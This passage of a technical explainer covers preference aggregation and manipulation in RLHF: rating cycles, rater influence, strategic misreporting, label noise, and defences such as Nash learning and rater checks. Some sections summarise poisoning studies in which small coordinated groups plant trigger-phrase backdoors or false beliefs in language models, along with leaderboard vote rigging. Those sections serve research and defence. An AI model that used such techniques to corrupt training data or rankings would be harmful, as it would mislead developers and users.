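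For some groups, averaging can't create a Condorcet cycle either. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as a brief, a medium and a long answer, and every rater likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Boudourides proves that with three options and full jumps, averaging Borda scores preserves this pattern for every rater on any network, as long as the permanent raters fit it. Nobody then ranks the medium answer last, so majorities can't form a cycle. Individual raters may still oscillate, for instance between the order brief, medium, long and its reverse.

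*Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks*, by Brill, Elkind and colleagues, models influence with majorities, where Boudourides uses Borda points. A person reconsiders two answers that are next to each other in their ranking and adopts the majority view of the people they listen to. Someone who listens to X, Y and Z stops at the ranking of one of them, even though those three have cyclic majorities. For example, if the person's ranking is 1, 2, 3, the majority supports 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. It prefers 3 to 1, but those two answers aren't next to each other, so the person never reconsiders them.

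### Stubborn people and random meetings

Opposed camps have a more robust effect when people meet at random. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, represent each opinion as a number. When an ordinary person meets someone, their opinion moves a fraction θ of the way towards the other person's. Stubborn people never change their opinions. If stubborn people with different opinions influence the group, ordinary people's opinions fluctuate forever, whatever their starting values.

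In the simplest case, one ordinary person is equally likely to meet a stubborn person whose opinion is 0 or one whose opinion is 1. With θ = ½, each meeting moves the ordinary person's opinion halfway to the stubborn person's. A run of meetings with the same stubborn person brings it close to 0 or 1, and runs of any length keep occurring with both, so it never settles. In the long run, the ordinary person's opinion is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

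These fluctuations have no period because they come from the random order of the meetings. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the expected opinions converge and that the long-run distribution of opinions doesn't depend on the initial opinions. In one of their simulations, two ordinary people stand in a line between two stubborn people, whose opinions stay at 0 and 1. The ordinary people's opinions keep fluctuating, but their averages over time approach ⅓ and ⅔.

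A large pool may therefore be much steadier than its members. In the case with one ordinary person and θ = ½, that person's opinion has a standard deviation of 0.29. The average of 100 such people who never meet each other has a standard deviation of 0.03. If they do meet, their opinions may fluctuate together, which would make the average less steady. Collecting labels over a long period also averages out some of the movement.

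### Do annotators influence one another?

There is little evidence on how much annotators affect each other's preferences. Studies of voting often assume that voters don't influence one another. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* calls this assumption unrealistic for people in a social network, because interaction makes their votes correlated. Paid annotators who work alone and never see each other's labels have fewer chances to interact than voters do.

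The closest evidence concerns suggestions from a language model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025), crowdworkers who were shown such suggestions while labelling deliberately ambiguous material shifted their labels towards the suggestions. According to the paper, crowdworkers may be particularly easy to influence, and specialists might resist more. The experiment shows that annotators can adopt an outside opinion on subjective questions, but not that they adopt each other's.

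Suggestions from one fixed model act like a permanent camp that every rater hears. They shift the pool towards the model's suggestions but do not make it oscillate. (If the suggestions come from the policy in training, annotators who follow them are conformists in the sense of the previous section.) Written guidelines have a similar effect because they are also fixed and shared. Calibration sessions, in which annotators compare their labels and discuss disagreements, could make the labels either settle or oscillate. A session that shows everyone the group average resembles the pooled case, which settles. If the annotators instead defer to a leader who in turn defers to them, the session resembles the team whose labels swing between 10% and 90%. Those swings require unusual behaviour, because the leader and the annotators must all completely abandon their own opinions at the same time.

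Influence among raters could more plausibly affect training by making their pooled votes noisier. If 100 raters judge a pair of answers and any two of their votes have a correlation of 0.05, their votes are about as informative as those of 17 independent raters. In the earlier example of a two-to-one cycle with 100 comparisons per pair, this correlation would raise the typical gap between two answers' scores from 0.15 to about 0.37 points. With β = 10, the policy would then give whichever answer happened to score higher about 97% of the probability the two share, up from 82%, so users would notice the policy's random changes more.

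No published study appears to have followed the same annotators over many rounds to see whether their rankings return to earlier positions. An experiment could test this by having two groups rank the same answers repeatedly and letting the members of only one group see one another's rankings between rounds.

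## How large a group must be in practice

The thresholds above assume that a bloc supplies the same share of the ratings for every pair and that the developer has unlimited data. These conditions rarely hold in practice. Experiments with corrupted labels and studies of public model rankings give a better idea of what a small group can do, and they suggest that its share of the whole pool can be a misleading measure of its power.

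### Burying a rival

A rater who wants one answer to win can sometimes help it by lying about two others. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from their Borda theorem and the long-known result in voting theory that the Borda count can reward misreporting.

In an example with 100 raters and three answers, 51 raters rank the answers B, A, C and 49 rank them A, B, C. With two Borda points for first place and one for second, B wins with 151 points to A's 149, and C gets none. If three of A's supporters instead report A, C, B, then B drops to 148 points and A wins, although 51 raters still rank B above A. The three raters changed only the order of B and C. If all 100 raters ranked their favourite's rival last, A would get 98 points, B 102 and C 100, so the answer that everyone honestly ranks last would overtake A.

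Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if at least three candidates can win, every deterministic rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences, unless it always picks the same voter's favourite.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to RLHF. It calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. It proves that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or a tenth with ten labellers. Collecting more data does not raise this limit. The limit arises because such a method must either follow one fixed labeller, whose favourite may be worthless to everyone else, or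 choose between two fixed options, which may both be worthless.

Ignoring the incentive can do as much harm. Suppose two labellers judge answers on accuracy and warmth. Answer a scores ½ on both, while answer b scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. One labeller cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. If the developer averages their honest reward functions, a wins. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, warmth cancels out and b wins. The first labeller's reward rises from ½ to ¾ and the second's falls from ½ to 0. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, a single strategic labeller reduces the average reward to almost zero.

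This example and the worst case concern a method that fits a separate reward function for each labeller, which lets one person exaggerate. When comparisons are pooled anonymously, each counts as one vote, so a person's influence depends on how many they supply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature, so a labeller gains little by exaggerating. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and the policy approaches the best one as labellers and comparisons increase. However, part of the error bound grows as k/√n, where k is the number of labellers. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The method also assumes that training can adjust every feature independently, which may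 not hold for a language model.

### Labels that are wrong at random

Errors without any coordination do surprisingly little harm to a reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer, after replacing some training labels with random ones:

| Random labels in the training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
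| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a model trained on half-random data keeps roughly three quarters of its advantage over chance.

Reversed labels do more damage. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with DPO on 19,852 comparisons. When they reversed a random 10% of the labels, the model won 45.9% of its contests against one trained on clean labels. When they reversed 30%, it won 34.5%. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, DPO and a variant called SimPO were the most sensitive to reversed labels of the methods tested.

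These results fit the earlier calculation for random and mirrored votes. Reversing 30% of labels at random shrinks each majority margin to 40% of its original size but doesn't change which side has the majority, so quality should decline gradually.

### Groups with a target

A coordinated group can have a much larger effect with fewer labels. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements, so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen company, politician or topic whenever the prompt contained a set phrase. It then trained 22 language models with DPO. Averaged over four targets, the phrase raised the frequency of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally.

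Larger models were not reliably less affected. The effect was 67 points in Llama-2-7B and 12 in Llama-2-13B, but 31 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 78 in Qwen-2.5-14B. These figures probably overstate how much raters can influence a model, because the experimenters rewrote the preferred answers, whereas raters can usually only choose between answers that a model has written.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples for Zephyr-7B, a small chatbot. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model then chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%.

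The effect was weaker in other tests. Hillel and colleagues call the results under DPO comparable, but their figures are far lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. In the main experiments, the model usually reverted to its old answers when asked to describe the animal freely. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. A preference for an insecure coding pattern carried over better to open-ended answers, appearing in 60% of solutions, perhaps because the model could already produce the pattern and training only had to make it more likely.

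### A few votes on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, rank language models with the same Bradley–Terry fit that reward models use, so they show how a few votes affect the scores before any policy training.

A vote between two models can change a third model's rank, because all the scores are fitted together. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this in a simulation with about 1.7 million past votes. Any given model appears in only about 1% of new contests, so a group that votes strategically only in those contests wastes most of its effort. By voting strategically in every contest, the simulated group raised a model's rank with a few hundred new votes.

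In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues connect this to burying under the Borda count. They added strategic votes to a set of about 100,000 and moved models up by as many as 20 places. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues instead searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader.

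| Study | Votes in the dataset | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | about 1.7 million | hundreds added | higher rank for a chosen model |
| Fleisig and colleagues | about 100,000 | under 2,000 added | 2 to 3 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | about 100,000 | up to 10,000 added | up to 20 places |
| Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 removed | new top model |
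| Huang and colleagues, MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 removed | new top model |

Removing two votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. Both votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it overtook another version that had been barely ahead. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote pushes a score in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. A loss in a contest that the model had a 95% chance of winning therefore pushes its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal. MT-bench was more robust, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because experts judged carefully designed questions.

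A group of raters could not usually do what this search did, because they would have to pick the two most influential votes after seeing all the others. The search mainly shows how close the top two models were.

The number of votes needed also depends on where the model ranks. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), raising a model by four places took 381 votes for the lowest-ranked model considered and 3,127 for the model in fifth place. Fleisig and colleagues find that models are easiest to move when they rank just below a cluster of slightly better ones.

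These changes in rank overstate the effect on RLHF. If a few votes reverse the order of two nearly tied answers, the policy barely changes, even with β = 10, as in the earlier example of a 0.015-point gap. Likewise, a model can pass 20 close competitors on a leaderboard with little change in its score.

### A small share of the pool can be most of a topic

Fleisig and colleagues also moved rankings without any dishonest votes. They added copies of real contests in a language where the chosen model did well, and as few as 500 copies changed some ranks. With up to 10,000 extra contests in Hungarian, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place. The group could move the rankings by choosing what people compared because rankings depend on the sampling distribution μ, as described earlier.

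In RLHF, a group can also concentrate on one topic in order to change the model's behaviour there. Suppose that the group supplies a share Q of the whole pool, all of it on one topic, and that the topic makes up a share s of everyone else's comparisons. The group's share of the comparisons on that topic is then

Q / (Q + s(1 − Q))

The table applies this formula to a group with 2% of the pool and gives the share a group would need to reverse a majority on the topic.

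| Topic's share of ordinary comparisons | Topic share of a group with 2% of the pool | Pool share needed to reverse a 60% majority | Pool share needed to reverse a 90% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 10% | 17% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 67% | 0.20% | 0.79% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The other thresholds shrink in the same way. If a topic makes up 1% of ordinary comparisons, the earlier bloc with the reverse ranking 3, 2, 1 would need only 0.20% to 0.38% of the whole pool to create a Condorcet cycle.

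The calculation assumes that the group can choose its topic. Paid labellers usually judge responses to prompts they are given, but users of a deployed chatbot write their own prompts, so feedback from users is more exposed to such a group.

It also treats each topic as a separate reward model, while a real reward model generalises between prompts. Generalisation can weaken the group's influence, because ordinary comparisons on related topics also affect the scores, but it can also spread that influence. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, models reacted to phrases that did not occur in the altered data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a narrower effect, in which reversing the labels on one topic makes the reward model score answers on that topic wrongly.

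Whether a group's share or its absolute number of labels matters more depends on what the other labels are about. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 examples that favoured a false news story with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. They suggest that the ordinary feedback could not cancel the attacker's because most of it was about other subjects. If so, the attacker supplied almost all of the relevant feedback, despite supplying under 1% of the total.

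Fleisig and colleagues found that on leaderboards, by contrast, the number of votes a group needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, because every new vote affects the same scores. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000.

### One-time shifts and sustained oscillation

All these studies compare a corrupted training run or ranking with a clean one, and they measure a shift between the two. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give a mathematical reason to expect a shift when the corrupted labels are fixed. They study DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from normalisation. For these policies, reversing a label adds the same vector to that comparison's gradient whatever the model has learned so far. A fixed set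 of reversed labels therefore pushes the model in one direction throughout training and moves the point where it settles.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on the shift for a version of DPO that leaves out the K comparisons whose reversal would matter most. If an attacker reverses at most K labels and the parameters stay in a bounded region, the model at every step stays within a fixed distance of the one that training without the attack would have produced.

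None of the studies described here retrained a model over several rounds while the group kept voting, so none measured sustained oscillation. Hillel and colleagues note that many developers retrain repeatedly on new user feedback, but their results come from single runs. Min and colleagues added votes one after another, but their simulated group always supported the same model and had no reason to change sides.

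Two competing companies might each have a reason to recruit voters whenever their own model fell to second place, and the lead could then keep switching between the two models. If the top two models were as close as they were in the Chatbot Arena data, each switch might take only a few votes.

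## Training methods and rater checks that prevent oscillation

The remedy for oscillation depends on its cause. When preferences are truly cyclic, the developer can change the training method so that the policy settles on a mixture of answers. When a bloc of raters distorts the merged comparisons, the developer needs information about individual raters, which those comparisons don't contain.

### A game whose solution is a mixture

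Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. The developer looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate against any opponent. Both sides have the same options, so the best guarantee is one half. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with a finite set of answers, it is also a maximal lottery, the result of a voting rule that Kreweras introduced in 1965.

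In the symmetric cycle, the solution is the even mixture, which wins half of its contests against each answer. A policy that gave answer 1 more often than answer 2 would lose to an opponent that always gave answer 3.

For unequal camps like X, Y and Z, each answer's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. With camps of 45%, 35% and 20%, a formula in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives 60% for answer 1, 10% for answer 2 and 30% for answer 3. A reward model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would rank answer 2 first.

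The solution depends only on P, not on the sampling distribution μ, if raters compare every pair. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Halpern and colleagues also report that when each rater supplies one anonymous comparison and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, no other rule does noticeably better in the worst case for the raters' average welfare.

### Reaching the solution without circling it

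The simplest way to look for the solution is self-play. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(η × its win rate against the current policy), where η is the step size. This is the earlier retraining loop with α = 1 and λ = 1. The policy moves away from the even mixture every round, much as a straight step along a circle's tangent ends slightly outside the circle.

Averaging the policies from all rounds solves this in theory, as described earlier. But to use the average, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call the storage and computation this requires enormous.

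A fixed anchor (a KL penalty towards a reference policy that never changes) can make the last policy converge, but only if the steps are small enough. In the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2, the settings (α = 0, β = 10) and (α = 0.9, β = 1) have the same resting point. With the first setting, the policy circles that point, while with the second, small deviations from it shrink by about 9% per round.

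The anchor also shifts the resting point. If the reference gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the resting point for these settings is about 45%, 18% and 37%, and answer 3 wins 55% of its contests against the policy at that resting point.

Optimistic updates avoid this bias. The method that Chen, Zhou and colleagues study changes each answer's log-probability by

η × (2 × current win rate − previous win rate)

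and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The rule treats the latest change in win rates as a forecast of the next one, so the policy starts to turn before it overshoots. With a = 0.2 and η = 2, ordinary self-play enlarges a small deviation by 2.6% per round, while the optimistic update shrinks it by 2.9%.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that the last policy converges if some solution gives every answer a positive probability and η times the largest majority margin is below ½. The policy may oscillate during an initial period, but after that its KL divergence from the solution falls exponentially. They compare methods by how many rounds they need to bring a policy's gap below δ, where the gap is twice the largest margin by which any answer beats the policy:

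| Method | What converges | Rounds needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | average of all policies | 1/δ² |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | last policy | 1/δ² |
| EGPO, another method with an anchor | last policy | 1/δ |
| Optimistic updates | last policy | log(1/δ) |

The condition on the solution is restrictive. It holds in a symmetric cycle but fails if there is a Condorcet winner, or if a fourth answer loses to all three in a cycle. A language model can write countless poor answers that no solution would include. An older theorem covers games with a single solution, but its bound on the number of rounds can be exponentially larger. The new guaranteed rate also falls with the cube of the smallest probability in the solution. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily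 slowly.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran the method on a cycle in which each answer always beats the next. A run that started close to answer 1 oscillated at first and then converged at a nearly steady rate. They report that neural network experiments also supported the theory.

A larger experiment tested a related method on a language model. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. Their method, DENPO, adds a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one, and it searches for opponents that reveal gaps in the data. They compared it with INPO, the self-play algorithm that also appeared in the COMAL experiments:

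| Training | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None | 36.4% |
| INPO, default step | 50.8% |
| INPO, step eight times larger | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step eight times larger | 55.1% |

The runs with the larger step also had a quarter of the KL penalty. DENPO was clearly more stable at these settings, but the experiment doesn't show that it can handle a cycle. The training preferences came from a reward model that gives each answer one score, so they contained no cycles.

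Nan and colleagues also prove that the number of samples self-play needs can grow exponentially with the update strength β, because the policy may almost never generate the answers that would beat it. A convergence theorem that assumes P is known does not account for this difficulty.

### A leader and a follower

Stackelberg learning from human feedback makes the game sequential, and neither player needs to randomise. A leader writes an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to write a better one. In a cycle, the follower responds to answer 1 with answer 3, to 3 with 2, and to 2 with 1. The leader therefore chooses the answer that loses by the smallest margin. With camps of 45%, 35% and 20%, that is answer 1, which wins 45% of its contests with answer 3.

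The leader-follower design should also reduce oscillation. The best response to a given answer depends only on P, so the follower's target does not change while the leader learns. Once the follower has learned these best responses, the leader's reward for each answer is fixed. In practice, though, the two learn together, with the follower learning faster, and the existing guarantee covers only the average policy.

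In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on preferences estimated from HelpSteer2. A preference model preferred the answers of the follower, which makes the second attempt, to those of the original model in 80% of comparisons, a standard RLHF model in 65.6%, a Nash-trained model in 59.4% and the leader in 60.5%. The leader tied with the Nash-trained model, so the follower's advantage came from the second attempt.

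In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and to 44.6% for the follower. But the follower's accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.5% to 61.9%.

The follower can also help an individual user find a preferred answer. If the three camps are equally large, three independent draws from the Nash mixture include a given user's favourite 70% of the time, while a leader's answer and two revisions always include it. A third revision would bring back the first answer, so the cycle now appears within the conversation.

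### Separate parts for ranking and cycling

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published a preference model that predicts the log-odds that one answer beats another by adding a circular term to the difference between their scores. This is the log-odds counterpart of Zwicker's split. Each answer has a direction in an abstract space, and the angle between two answers' directions determines which one gains from the circular term. Three directions 120 degrees apart produce a symmetric cycle.

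On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the preference model averaged 57.6% accuracy on a 2-billion-parameter base, compared with 55.9% for a Bradley–Terry model. On an 8-billion-parameter base, the figures were 70.9% and 70.1%. This second gain may be noise, because removing individual components from a larger version of the 8-billion-parameter model changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.6 points. The gain was larger when the smaller preference model was used to train a language model. That language model had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley–Terry preferences and an ordinary self-play algorithm.

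The training schedule gives the circular term a weight of 1 − 1/√t in round t, which is 0% in the first round, 29% in the second and 42% in the third and last. The lack of visible circling in these runs is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with the full cyclic preferences.

### Objections to these methods

A policy that mixes its answers is inconsistent by design. With the 60%, 10% and 30% mixture, two users who ask the same question get different answers 54% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where reliability matters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a spread of answers represents a divided population better than an arbitrary winner does.

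When there is no cycle and 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, Nash learning always gives that answer, and a shift of two percentage points makes it always give the other. A small bloc whose size varies could therefore cause large swings. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that such a policy gains little from offering users several answers, since the answers may all be the same. They propose a game with more players in which each answer has to beat several others at once. If a user picks their favourite of k answers from the resulting policy, it is at least as good as any single competing answer with probability at least k/(k + 1), or 75% for three answers.

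Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, the principle that an answer shouldn't lose probability when raters rank it higher. Suppose 35% of raters rank the answers as X does, 35% as Y does and 20% as Z does, while the remaining 10% rank them 2, 1, 3. The maximal lottery gives answer 1 a probability of 75%. If the last group moves answer 1 to first place, it joins X's camp, which grows to 45%, and answer 1's probability drops to 60%. The change widens answer 1's lead over answer 2, which raises answer 3's probability.

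*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure and two others: maximal lotteries don't give groups influence in proportion to their size, and they don't limit what a group can gain by misreporting. The paper proposes making each answer's probability proportional to its worst head-to-head result. In the example with camps of 45%, 35% and 20%, the resulting probabilities match the camps' shares exactly. They also change gradually in response to small changes in P.

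They tested the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A group that misreported strategically raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.1 under a version of their method. The purely proportional version won 60% of its contests against randomly chosen films, compared with 77% for Nash learning and 78% for RLHF.

Pairwise preference models can also require more computation than reward models. To compare 64 answers with each other, a pairwise model has to judge 2,016 pairs, while a reward model computes 64 scores. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation because their model computes each answer's score and direction only once.

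### Checks on individual raters

None of these methods shows whether a cycle comes from ordinary disagreement or from a bloc of raters. To find out, the developer has to record who supplied each label.

The simplest use of such records is to cap the number of comparisons counted from each rater. Suppose ten people supply 2,000 comparisons on a topic and 1,000 other raters supply one each. The ten then supply two thirds of the comparisons. A cap of five per rater reduces their share to 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%. The cap is useless if one person can open many accounts.

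Consistency checks repeat a comparison, swap the order of the answers or include questions with known answers. They can catch careless raters and raters whose choices form a cycle, but a fixed bloc that always ranks the answers 3, 2, 1 passes every consistency test. Known answers help little where people legitimately differ. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that preference data is difficult to check with ordinary quality checks because it lacks a correct answer.

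A developer can also estimate each rater's reliability and give less weight to the ratings of unreliable raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models with one reliability parameter per rater, but notes that the parameter is the same in every context. A rater who judges code well and reverses every vote on politics would get a single score that is misleading for both subjects.

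Some developers cluster raters by demographics or voting patterns and fit a reward model to each cluster, which keeps more information than fitting a single model to all raters. If the clusters matched X, Y and Z, none of the three models would have to represent a cycle. But the cycle would return if the developer then combined the models by majority vote.

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the groups under mild conditions, but one is not. In a two-to-one cycle with equal camps, raters who prefer answer 1 to 2 belong to X or Z, and half of those raters prefer 2 to 3. If every rater instead voted randomly with two-to-one odds on each pair, two thirds of those who preferred 1 to 2 would also prefer 2 to 3, but the table of pooled shares would be the same.

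The main weakness of these checks is that a sincere minority can look exactly like a contrarian bloc. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers' answers had the same statistical pattern as honest raters' answers, and the spammers who stood out were unusually repetitive rather than random. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone.

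Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found that removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best, which is far below the 22.6% bloc in the earlier example. Removing that bloc would restore the order 1, 2, 3, but if its members were sincere, it would also discard the real preferences of more than a fifth of the raters. The developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the members are sincere, and needs other evidence, such as signs that the accounts coordinate. Even filtering only for inconsistency can have large effects. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

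### Reporting disagreement instead of averaging it

Distributional preference learning doesn't require rater identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, answer i has a mean m_i and a standard deviation s_i, and the model predicts that i beats j with probability

Φ((m_i − m_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards.

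In a test on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The model therefore detected the hidden disagreement without data on which standard each rater had used.

A developer can then avoid answers that some raters would strongly reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared harmful and safe answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's score distribution, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

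The method doesn't resolve cycles. In the version above, the answer with the higher mean always wins the predicted majority, so the predictions can't form a cycle. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores and can represent weak cycles. Suppose answer 1 scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, answer 2 scores 1, 6 or 8, and answer 3 scores 3, 5 or 7. Each answer then beats the next with probability 5/9, and answer 3 beats answer 1 with the same probability. But to rank the answers, the developer still has to reduce each distribution to one number, which removes the cycle. The method works from merged comparisons, so it can't identify a bloc of raters either.

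### Why Nash learning doesn't stop a reactive bloc

Nash learning solves a game with a fixed P, but a reactive bloc changes P after every round. In the earlier example with a 25% bloc, answer A gets 45% of the votes when the model favours A and 70% when it favours B. With two answers, the Nash solution is the majority's choice, so a developer who solves the game exactly in each round gets B, then A, then B again.

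Small steps reduce oscillation, whatever the training objective. For example, if the developer makes one self-play update per round with η = 1, A's log-odds fall by 0.05 when the model favours A and rise by 0.2 when it favours B. Once the model is close to an even split, its probability of choosing A stays between about 49% and 55% instead of alternating between extremes.

Optimistic updates make this loop less stable. If the contrarian bloc reacts in proportion to how often the model gives each answer, the policy can settle at giving answer A 80% of the time, where the raters are evenly split. Ordinary self-play is stable there for η below 50, but optimistic updates are stable only for η below about 17. Optimistic updates extrapolate, which helps when the policy circles but makes it overshoot more when it moves back and forth. Keeping old labels and hiding which answer the current model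 favours both weaken the bloc's effect.

### What to monitor

A developer can find out which cause is responsible by having a randomly chosen panel of raters compare the same answers after every round. With three answers and n labels per pair, the estimate of the circular remainder c has a standard error of about 0.29/√n. For the weak cycle that the reversed bloc created (c = 1/28), c is twice its standard error at about 260 labels per pair. Testing each majority separately to the same standard would take nearly 800 labels per pair.

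A large remainder doesn't by itself mean that the policy will oscillate. When all raters share one ranking, c is ⅙, but the policy doesn't circle because it concentrates on the top answer. The developer should therefore substitute c into the earlier condition for instability, using the policy's average probabilities over several rounds to estimate the resting point.

A developer can also track which answer leads after each round for each prompt. In a cycle, the lead should always pass in the same direction, from answer 1 to 3 to 2. If only independent sampling noise changes the leader, both directions are equally likely, even when some answers lead more often than others. By counting the changes in each direction across hundreds of prompts, the developer can detect a cycle within a few rounds, long before any one prompt completes several cycles.

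The period of these changes helps to separate the remaining causes:

| Cause | Panel's votes on the same pairs | Changes of leader | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | constant apart from random error | random, with no period | more labels |
| True cycle in a retraining loop | constant, with a circular remainder | same direction each time; about 4 rounds per turn at α = 0 and 14 at α = 0.9 when circling begins | smaller updates, a fixed anchor or optimistic updates |
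| Fixed bloc | one lasting shift when the bloc arrives | one change, unless the bloc creates a cycle | limits per rater and group models |
| Reactive bloc | move against the model's latest favourite | back and forth, every two rounds with fresh labels | smaller steps, old labels and blind comparisons |
| Raters who influence one another | can change even if the model stays the same | period depends on who follows whom | independent labelling |

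The panel's votes can reveal a reactive bloc only if the panel includes some of its members. Individual raters also change their minds for ordinary reasons, so evidence of a reactive bloc would be votes that repeatedly shift against the model's latest favourite and shift back when the favourite changes back.
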